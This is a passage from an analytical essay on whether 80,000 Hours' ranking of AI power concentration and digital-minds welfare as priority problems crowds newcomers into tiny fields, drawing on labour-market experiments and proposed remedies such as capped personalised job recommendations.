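The profile's advice is much more cautious than the problem's second place on the list suggests. 80,000 Hours thinks most people should keep the risk in mind but not work on it directly, because badly planned work could backfire. Publicity might give ideas to people who want power, or lead rivals to seize it first. Stricter government control of AI companies could make a takeover by a company harder but a takeover by officials easier. A reader who sees only the ranking wouldn't know that an extra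 person in this field could do real harm.

### The moral status of digital minds

80,000 Hours uses "digital minds" to mean AI systems that share some important features with animal minds. A being has moral status if it deserves consideration for its own sake, as most people think a dog does. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* describes two opposite possible mistakes about AI systems. People might mistreat enormous numbers of beings that can suffer, perhaps on the scale of factory farming, or lose control of systems that feel nothing by giving them freedom.

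Nobody has a reliable way to tell which AI systems, if any, are conscious. A chatbot trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. In a 2020 survey, about 82% of philosophers thought or leaned towards thinking that the AI systems of the time were not conscious. Nearly 40% leaned towards thinking that future systems would be conscious, while 27% leaned against. More recently, Rethink Priorities scored language models on over 200 indicators from 13 theories of consciousness. According to Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the models scored much higher than a 1960s chatbot but far lower than humans.

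80,000 Hours published its profile, *Is understanding the moral status of digital minds a pressing world problem?*, in September 2024. In it, Fenwick (2024) explained that the problem was not among the top ones because it was an emerging challenge without a full field devoted to it. The list now groups it with several other emerging challenges, including gradual disempowerment, in which competition pushes people to gradually hand over control to AI, and space governance, which concerns early decisions about humanity's expansion beyond Earth. In January 2026 these challenges shared fourth place.

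80,000 Hours counted a few dozen people working on power concentration and a few dozen working on digital minds. It cited the small number as a reason to rank power concentration near the top, but cited the lack of a developed field as a reason not to rank digital minds there. The two decisions are consistent if 80,000 Hours is more confident that work on power concentration matters. Fenwick estimated at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that current efforts on digital minds would have good effects lasting thousands or millions of years. Even so, Todd thinks the right person could do more good by pioneering work on an emerging problem than by working on one of the top three.

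### How much the fields have grown

Neither field seems to have a yearly headcount. The table combines the 80,000 Hours profile of digital minds, which describes the field in 2024, with later reports from the Digital Minds Newsletter, beginning with *Digital Minds in 2025*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A few dozen on the most important questions | No count | No count |
| Organisations | Eleos AI opened | PRISM and the California Institute for Machine Consciousness opened, and the Global Priorities Institute closed | Reciprocal Research and Cambridge Digital Minds opened |
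| Funding | Little dedicated money | First large call for proposals, from three funders | Another call from Longview Philanthropy, one of the three |
| Ways to train | Internships and assistant posts with academics | Research and career-transition fellowships | Programmes at MATS, SPAR, Future Impact Group, Neuromatch and Cambridge |
| Vacancies | Few | No count | Three in the newsletter's first 2026 report |

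The field has grown, but the number of organisations is a poor guide to how many people have joined, because some of the new jobs went to people who already worked on the subject. For example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom 80,000 Hours had listed at Open Philanthropy, moved to the AI company Anthropic.

Places to train seem to be growing faster than jobs. Two of the three vacancies in early 2026, one full-time and one part-time, were at New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy. The third was for an adviser at Longview, which didn't advertise the hiring round on its website. The newsletter probably missed some jobs. But in the same months, five programmes were offering or preparing to offer training, and an incubator run by the non-profit Sentient Futures brought together over 120 mentors and mentees, though only some of its 50 projects concerned AI.

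Several of these programmes also share mentors. Staff at Eleos supervise fellows at both MATS and the Future Impact Group, and the New York centre has projects with the Future Impact Group and SPAR. So a new programme doesn't necessarily add people who can supervise beginners. Longview's latest call, reported in *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, again offers fellowships for people who want to move into the field. Unless employers create permanent posts, these fellowships will help them only while the money lasts.

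There is even less information about power concentration. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant programme, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. At $500,000 a post, the programme would pay eight people for a year. 80,000 Hours names six organisations that have studied the problem or are interested in it, including Forethought, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. A LessWrong post, also called *Extreme power concentration*, names three as doing most of the work: Forethought, Formation Research and the author's own group, EuroSafeAI. Only Forethought is on both lists, so people who follow the field closely disagree about who is in it.

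80,000 Hours' figures are too inconsistent to show whether the gaps are closing. It puts the number of people working on power concentration at "only a handful" in its problem list, a few dozen in its problem profile and tens in its career guide. For digital minds, the profile gave a few dozen people in 2024, but the 2026 career guide gives only a handful, although the field had grown in between. The guide may be counting only people who work on how society should treat AI systems, in which case the two figures aren't comparable.

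### Whether the list led or followed

The research came before the listing in both cases. *AI-Enabled Coups* supplied most of the material for the first profile on power grabs. For digital minds, a Google engineer's claim that a chatbot was sentient drew public attention in 2022, and 19 researchers published a long study of possible consciousness in AI in 2023. Eleos opened in October 2024, a month after the 80,000 Hours profile, so its founders had probably been planning it for some time.

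Funders and AI companies also gave people reasons to enter the field in 2025. Anthropic expanded its work on the welfare of its models, and the three funders made their first call for proposals. The newsletter's highlights of that year mention 80,000 Hours only for its interview with Kyle Fish, Anthropic's AI welfare researcher. This suggests the list was at most one influence among several. It could still have brought in some of the people who applied for fellowships in 2026, but there are no published figures to test this.

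The researchers and the adviser are also less separate on power concentration. Hadshar co-wrote the original paper and then the profile that explains how neglected the problem is. Readers who want to work on it can fill in a form run by Forethought, which passes their details to other researchers. The profile isn't an independent check on the paper, though hardly anyone else could have written it in such a new field.

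### The costs of listing a problem early

80,000 Hours acknowledged in June 2025 that it didn't have well-developed career advice for all the newly listed problems. It suggested starting by reading the profiles or listening to the podcast. It still knows of no projects on power concentration to which it would confidently send large numbers of people, and it warns that there are few jobs in the area.

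80,000 Hours gives fuller advice on digital minds, but the advice is demanding. Newcomers may need several years of reading, research experience and independent writing before they can get a suitable post. It also warns that these questions are easy to study badly, for instance by speculating without evidence, and recommends learning from the most careful researchers. This is good advice for the first few newcomers, but a few dozen researchers can't closely supervise hundreds of people.

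80,000 Hours adds that many people interested in digital minds may do best to start in AI safety or AI governance and switch later. This is sensible for someone who needs a salary and a mentor, but it means competing for the same jobs as everyone else entering those fields. Work on power concentration also needs many of the same skills, since the recommended projects include checking AI models for secret loyalties and improving security at AI companies. Promoting these problems may therefore change people's long-term goals without reducing competition for their first jobs.

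The fields are also very small compared with the number of people looking for work. If each had 36 people and both doubled, they would take on 72 newcomers, about 3% of the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. That would not make AI safety noticeably less crowded, but 36 newcomers to either field, fewer than 3% of the people 80,000 Hours advised in 2024, could easily be more than it can supervise. 80,000 Hours' points system is too coarse to show this, so staff would have to notice the shortage of mentors and jobs by some other means.

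### What the first person can do

If everyone waited for somebody else to create a field's first jobs, there would never be any. Other people may also make the important decisions while those who want to enter the field wait for employers and mentors. By the end of 2025, legislators in Ohio, South Carolina and Washington had introduced bills to ban legal personhood for AI. In a review of 24 types of AI risk, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that AI welfare received the least attention in governance.

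The first person to enter a field can shape which questions its researchers study, found an organisation, write the introduction that everyone else reads, or become the person officials call when the subject becomes important. Hadshar, announcing the power concentration profile in *New 80k problem profile*, thought it was one of the only accounts of the overall risk. The fiftieth person to enter the field can improve on such an account, but the gap will already have been filled.

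If returns diminish logarithmically, the fiftieth newcomer to a field of 36 adds about 43% as much as the first. In a field of 1,100, which is McAleese's estimate for AI safety, the fiftieth adds 96% as much, so the order of arrival hardly matters. But returns may increase at first in a very small field, and the tenth person might achieve more than the first, because early researchers can check each other's work and divide up the questions, and later ones have colleagues, methods and perhaps a salary.

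Early entrants can also help others enter the field. Todd gives the example of Neel Nanda, a mathematics student who had expected to go into finance or take a master's degree. 80,000 Hours introduced Nanda to AI safety researchers, and Nanda now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally. Nanda has also mentored many newer researchers, which has helped that line of research grow. However, the guide naturally features someone who succeeded, and people who entered small fields equally early and later gave up are much harder to find.

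Listing a problem early therefore makes most sense for people who can work without much supervision, raise money or create jobs for others. An established academic could spend a day a week on digital minds and lose little if the field stalled. A new graduate who needs a mentor and a salary takes a much bigger risk. The profiles mostly account for this difference, but the ranked list is the same for both.

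### Signs of a new crowd

If the list had crowded either field, fellowships might receive more applications for each place while the number of mentors stayed the same. People might move from one fellowship to the next because there were no permanent jobs, and researchers might notice more newcomers proposing the same few projects. These would be better signs of crowding than growth alone, because 80,000 Hours promoted these problems in the hope that more people would work on them.

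Programmes could help identify the cause by publishing monthly application figures and asking applicants where they first heard of the problem. A jump in applications soon after September 2024 or June 2025 would suggest that 80,000 Hours was the cause, while a jump after a funding call or an Anthropic announcement would suggest a different cause. Space governance would be a useful comparison if it had attracted less new money than digital minds. If interest in both rose by similar amounts after 80,000 Hours listed them together, the list probably had some effect.

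Forethought may already have the most useful figures on power concentration. Its form records people who want to work on the problem, though Forethought warns that it won't reply to everyone and can offer funding or mentoring only in some cases. If 500 people had filled in the form and only 20 had found a grant, a mentor or a job, many people would be trying to enter a field that had hardly grown.

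## Experiments on job-search advice and ways to spread people out

Nobody has run a trial that could show whether career advice crowds people into the same AI safety jobs, but economists have run such trials with ordinary job-seekers. In the largest trial of advice, the advice helped people when few of their competitors had it and didn't help when most did.

### Suggesting other occupations

In *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019) invited 300 job-seekers in Edinburgh to search for real vacancies in a computer room once a week for 12 weeks. After three weeks, half of them could use a different search site. They entered the occupation they wanted, and the site listed others that people often moved into from that one or that needed similar skills. Maps showed which kinds of work had the most vacancies per unemployed person.

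The group with the new site searched more widely and got 44% more job interviews. Most of the gain went to people who had been searching narrowly, whose interviews doubled. People who had already been looking at many occupations narrowed their search and got no clear benefit. The trial found no sign that more people got jobs, but it was too small to settle that. The researchers also warned that they could not tell how wider use of the site would affect other job-seekers.

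Later trials suggest that this kind of advice can lead to jobs. In *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (2026), the same three economists, Belot, Kircher and Muller, found that the advice made long-term unemployed people considerably more likely to find stable work. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) reports that suggestions raised applications to the suggested occupations by 21% among people who were realistic or optimistic about their prospects. The effect was concentrated among those who already saw openings outside their usual work. If career changers are similar, a ranking mostly sways people who were already considering the top-ranked problem.

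### Gains at other people's expense

In an ordinary trial, a programme can appear to raise employment when it only shifts jobs from some people to others. Suppose a town has 100 job-seekers and 40 vacancies, and a programme helps half of the job-seekers. If 25 of the people it helps find work and 15 of the others do, the programme seems to raise a person's chances from 30% to 50%. But 40 people would have found work without it. Researchers can see this only by comparing the town with a similar one that has no programme, where 40% of job-seekers find work. If they also vary the share of people helped from town to town, they can see how the effects change as the programme grows.

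Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, ran an experiment in France with nearly 30,000 young, educated job-seekers. Private agencies offered them intensive help with finding a job and settling into it. The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 areas a share of eligible people who would be offered the help (none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all), then randomly chose who would get the offer.

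According to J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong, people with the offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job after eight months than people in the same area without it. But the people without it were 2.1 points less likely to have one than job-seekers in areas with no programme. Compared with those areas, the offer therefore raised the chance of a long-term job by about 0.4 of a point, too little to distinguish from zero. In the most competitive job markets, people without the offer were 7.7 points worse off. After a year, the gap between people with and without the offer in the same area had disappeared.

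Only 35% of people who received an offer took it up. Those who did may have gained more than these averages suggest, partly at the expense of people who had turned the offer down. The agencies could earn up to €2,100 per person, so the government spent a lot on a programme that changed who got the jobs.

### When everyone gets similar advice

In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (2023), Altmann, Glenny and colleagues tested automated advice on all 92,098 people who were receiving unemployment benefit in Denmark on 17 March 2019. Recipients must log in to the state job site at least once a week. On the site, one group saw how many vacancies were open nearby in the occupations they had listed. Another saw up to three alternative occupations that people in their position had often moved into. A third group saw both, and the rest saw only general information about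 the site.

No job-seekers got advice in 10 of Denmark's 98 municipalities. In 44 others 60% did, and in the remaining 44 90% did. People also look for work in neighbouring towns, so the researchers calculated the share of job-seekers who got advice across each municipality and those bordering it.

In areas where fewer than half of job-seekers had advice, those with one of the two kinds earned about 8.5% more over the next year than those without. Where between half and three-quarters had it, the suggestions made no difference and the vacancy counts raised earnings by only 2.1%. Where more than three-quarters had it, none of the advice helped.

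People without help lost out in France, but in Denmark they lost nothing and may even have gained. The crowding in Denmark hurt those with advice, because job-seekers with similar profiles got similar suggestions and then competed with one another. Job applications fit this explanation. When few people had advice, those who did applied in occupations with fewer applicants per vacancy, and this advantage shrank as more people got advice.

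The table uses the researchers' estimates for the suggested occupations to calculate how a person's yearly earnings change, compared with a place where nobody gets advice. Average earnings in the trial were about 146,000 kroner.

| Share with advice | Gain for people with advice (kroner) | Gain for people without (kroner) | Average gain (kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 25% | 13,800 | 2,000 | 4,900 |
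| 50% | 9,300 | 4,000 | 6,600 |
| 75% | 4,700 | 5,900 | 5,000 |
| 100% | 100 | – | 100 |

On these figures, advising about half of the job-seekers does the most good, and advising all of them does almost no good. The gain for people without advice is uncertain, but advising about half is still best if that gain is zero.

The direction of these effects is more credible than their size. The suggestions raised the share of applications going to the suggested occupations by only 0.6 percentage points, from 26.5% to 27.1%, which seems very little to produce an 8.7% rise in earnings. The biggest gains also come from a small part of the country. Ten municipalities had no one receiving advice, and everywhere else at least 60% of people received it. Nearly all the people who received advice in areas where it was rare must therefore have lived beside one of those ten.

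Altmann and colleagues suggest giving each kind of advice only to the people it helps most. Suggesting alternative occupations mainly helped people whose usual work had few vacancies, while showing vacancy counts seemed more useful to people whose usual work had many.

### What carries over to AI safety

The Danish site suggested different occupations to different people, from a list of about 1,020, and still caused crowding. 80,000 Hours gives everyone the same ranked list of problems, so its readers are even more likely to compete with one another.

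How much this matters depends on what share of a job's applicants have had the same advice, which nobody knows for AI safety. The employers who gave usable answers to 80,000 Hours' survey found about a fifth of their top candidates through its job board. If only a fifth of applicants had followed 80,000 Hours' advice, the Danish results suggest it would still help them. But many of the other applicants may have read its problem list before applying by another route.

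Junior research posts look most like the French job markets with the worst displacement, where many educated people competed for a few jobs. A beginner who gets a fellowship usually takes a place that another beginner would have had. An experienced manager who takes a post that would otherwise have stayed empty displaces nobody, and may make it possible to hire others. Advice to people with rare skills should therefore add more to the field than the same advice to new graduates.

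These trials measured jobs and earnings, so a job counted the same whoever got it. In AI safety, hiring a much better researcher may be worthwhile even if someone else misses out on the job. The main argument for attracting more applicants than there are jobs is that better people may be hired, but the trials can't show how often advice has that effect.

80,000 Hours could not easily copy the Danish design, because AI safety employers often recruit across countries. It could instead randomise which vacancies it highlights. For example, it could highlight a quarter of the similar jobs on its board in one month and three-quarters in another, then ask employers how many suitable people applied to each job. If the highlighted jobs gained only as many suitable applicants as the others lost, highlighting would spread applicants out without attracting new ones.

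### Eight remedies and what they cost

80,000 Hours already uses some of the possible remedies for crowding. The table describes what it does as far as its public pages show.

| Remedy | What 80,000 Hours does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend different jobs to different users | Has a trial version | Software, and some less suitable matches |
| Recommend shares instead of an order | Gives rough shares in its guide to coordination, but not on the problem list | Up-to-date headcounts for each field |
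| Show how many people have applied | No | Employers have to supply the numbers |
| State the odds on each listing | No | Employers have to supply the numbers, and some good people may not apply |
| Survey who is training for what | Collects people's details but publishes no totals | Staff time, and the risk of misleading readers |
| Forecast needs at the date of arrival | Considers future needs but publishes no forecasts | Research time, and the damage from wrong forecasts |
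| Headhunt | Yes | About a month of a headhunter's time per known placement |
| Cap applications | No | Some good applicants miss out |

### Personal recommendations with a limit

The most promising remedy is to recommend different jobs to different people and limit how many people see each one. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) explains that software which ranks vacancies separately for each job-seeker may still send many of them to the same one. To correct this, the software can score how well each person suits each vacancy, then share out the vacancies so that none appears on too many lists. *ReCon* uses this approach and did well on both spread and suitability with two sets of real job-market data, but its designers did not test it on people looking for work.

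Suppose a job board with 100 vacancies recommends five to each of 1,000 users. If ten vacancies at famous employers appear on 400 lists each, the other 90 appear on an average of only about 11. Limiting each vacancy to 100 lists raises that average to about 44, though some users will see a job that suits them slightly less well. The limit should be higher where an employer has several posts to fill or wants a skill that few people have.

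In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested limits like these on applications to New York's public high schools. Pupils rank their choices from more than 900 programmes, and a central system gives each pupil a place. The city tells pupils when their chance of getting into a programme is at least 99%. In simulations, the researchers recommended good nearby programmes to every pupil with such a high chance. The 99% was accurate only while most of those pupils applied elsewhere, so acceptance rates fell steeply as more of them followed the advice. Pupils with the fewest alternatives suffered most.

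The researchers therefore reran the previous year's admissions with extra simulated applications, assuming that 40% of pupils would follow a recommendation. For each programme, they worked out how many recommendations they could send while keeping the acceptance rate for high-chance pupils at 95%. They chose the best set of recommendations within those limits.

The researchers sent recommendations to 444 randomly chosen pupils and compared them with 822 others. Of the pupils who got recommendations, 16.4% applied to a programme on their list, while 10.5% of the comparison group applied to one the researchers would have recommended. In the first group, 5.6% got a place, compared with 3.3% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. No recommended programme turned down a pupil who got the advice.

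This is good evidence that people follow limited recommendations, but it hardly tests whether the limits prevent crowding. The researchers kept the trial small for safety, and only one pupil in the comparison group was turned down by a programme they would have been recommended. In the simulations, even if everyone followed the advice, only 873 of 4,982 eligible pupils could get into the trial's 15 programmes without pushing out others with a high chance of admission. That is far more than the 42 who got in that year, but advice alone couldn't help the rest, who would need more places at good schools.

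In late 2025, 80,000 Hours launched a trial version of a user portal with job recommendations, application tracking and AdvisorBot, which gives career advice and helps people prepare for calls. Staff have not said whether the portal limits how often it recommends a vacancy. Building it took time from other work, and the job board missed its target for clicks that quarter. Staff also tested other ways of ranking jobs and kept their existing one, but have not said whether they considered how well each method spread applicants across jobs.

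New York knows the number of places, the entry rules and every application. 80,000 Hours has little of this information for the jobs it lists, but it could still start with a rough limit and adjust it when employers report too many or too few suitable applicants.

Readers may not know what to do with a figure like 40%, so the portal could also apply the shares for them. It could show one problem first to 40% of suitable users and another first to 20%, and explain why the order varies. Nobody seems to have tested this against showing everyone the same ranking. 80,000 Hours would first need reliable headcounts for each problem.

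### Applicant numbers and odds

Crowding is getting worse in the wider job market too. *Congestion and signaling in the job market* (2025), a blog post, quotes figures from the hiring-software company Greenhouse showing an average of 242 applications per opening, nearly three times as many as in 2017. If job-seekers could see how many others had applied, they might go elsewhere, but they might also take a large number as a sign that the job was good.

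*The More You Know* (Gee, 2017) reports an experiment with 2.3 million people on LinkedIn. Those who saw the number of applicants for a job were 3.5% more likely to finish an application, and the effect was larger for women. Showing the number therefore encouraged slightly more applications than it deterred.

Bhole, Fradkin and Horton (2021) got a more useful result in three experiments on Facebook's job board, reported in *Information About Vacancy Competition Redirects Job Search*. Applications to jobs with fewer than five applicants rose by 3.8%, while applications to crowded jobs fell. Bhole and colleagues think the results differed from LinkedIn's because of when users saw the number of applicants. LinkedIn users saw it only after opening an advertisement, whereas Facebook users saw it in the list of jobs and could compare. In the published version, *Competition avoidance vs. herding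 in job search*, Fradkin, Bhole and Horton (2026) add a survey experiment and conclude that job-seekers prefer to avoid competition instead of treating popularity as a sign of quality.

AI safety applicants may behave differently from job seekers on Facebook. Most of the Facebook jobs didn't require a degree, and some people in effective altruism seem to find a job more attractive because many others want it. The effect was also small, about four extra applications for every hundred that jobs with few applicants would otherwise have received. Still, applicant numbers are easy to display once an employer provides them, and the Facebook results suggest putting them in the list of vacancies. 80,000 Hours can count clicks on its own board, but employers also receive applications from elsewhere, and the portal's tracking tool could supply only some of the missing data.

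Odds would be more useful than a count, but they are harder to state fairly. If 200 people apply for two posts, the average chance is 1%. But if only ten of them have the experience the employer wants, those ten have a 20% chance and everyone else has almost none. An employer could avoid misleading people by giving the odds for applicants with different levels of experience and describing the people it interviewed last time. As in New York, the odds will change if many people respond to them, so each figure needs a date.

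Stating poor odds could deter some excellent candidates who underestimate themselves. Gee's result is mildly reassuring because information about competition didn't reduce applications overall. But seeing how many people have applied is less discouraging than reading that 99% of them failed.

### Surveys and forecasts

A survey of people in training could warn readers about competition for jobs before those people start applying. The evidence that readers would respond is indirect. The Facebook experiments show that people respond to news of competition for a particular job, but nobody has tested whether they respond to news of competition they may face in three years.

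80,000 Hours used to survey people who wanted to work on catastrophic risks and share their answers with employers. It now collects this information through the portal. This helps employers find candidates but doesn't tell candidates how many others have the same plans. 80,000 Hours has been cautious about releasing such figures because incomplete data misled people in the past. Fellowships could publish more reliable numbers with little effort, since they know how many people finish each year and what they trained for.

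Forecasting what employers will need when people finish training is harder. The New York researchers repeated their calculations with applications from a year later. The new limits for each programme were closely related to the earlier ones, but differed by an average of 48 recommendations, compared with an average original limit of 144. For four of the 15 programmes, the limit fell to zero. Those changes came after only one year, in a school system with fixed rules. AI safety employers' needs depend on grants and on what AI systems can do, so a forecast for 2030 could easily be much less accurate.

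A wrong forecast that thousands of people trust could also do more harm than no forecast. Forecasts make the most sense for training that lasts a few months. For longer training, an adviser would do better to publish a wide range and recommend skills that several fields need.

### Headhunting and caps

A headhunter can approach a few suitable people without announcing a shortage to everyone else. This avoids a rush, but, as in France, the person who gets the job may displace someone who would have done it nearly as well.

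De Santis reports that 80,000 Hours ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one recent quarter. A headhunter typically works on at least five searches a week. At the earlier rate of one known placement for every 20 searches, each placement takes about four weeks of a headhunter's time, which costs £6,500 to £8,400 at the salaries advertised in 2026. This excludes the cost of software and the candidate database. That is a reasonable price for filling a senior post that would otherwise stay empty, but far too high for placing thousands of beginners.

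A cap on applications reduces the number that employers have to read. Horton, Vasserman and Watt (2024), in *Reducing congestion in labor markets*, tested a mild version on an online job market. Half of about 46,000 job posts stopped taking applications after reaching a limit, but the employer could reopen them with one click. These posts received fewer applications on average, and the chance that someone was hired did not visibly drop.

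Limits can also block useful applications. Field, Garlick and colleagues (2023, *Why Don't Jobseekers Search More?*) made it easier to start an application on a job site in Pakistan. Applications rose by 600%, and the extra ones were about as worthwhile as the rest. Some people had been missing good jobs because they found it hard to start applying.

Caps on applications are a poor fit for AI safety research jobs if a few applicants are much better than everyone else, because the best person may apply after the cap is reached. They also favour people who check the job board every day. They make more sense for operations jobs, where many applicants could do the work well. Employers can also lift a cap at any time.

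Some job sites are trying a gentler method that lets each person send a few signals to the employers that interest them most. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that such signals can benefit applicants. 80,000 Hours could give every portal user three signals a month. Small organisations would learn which applicants really wanted to work there, and applicants could still apply elsewhere.
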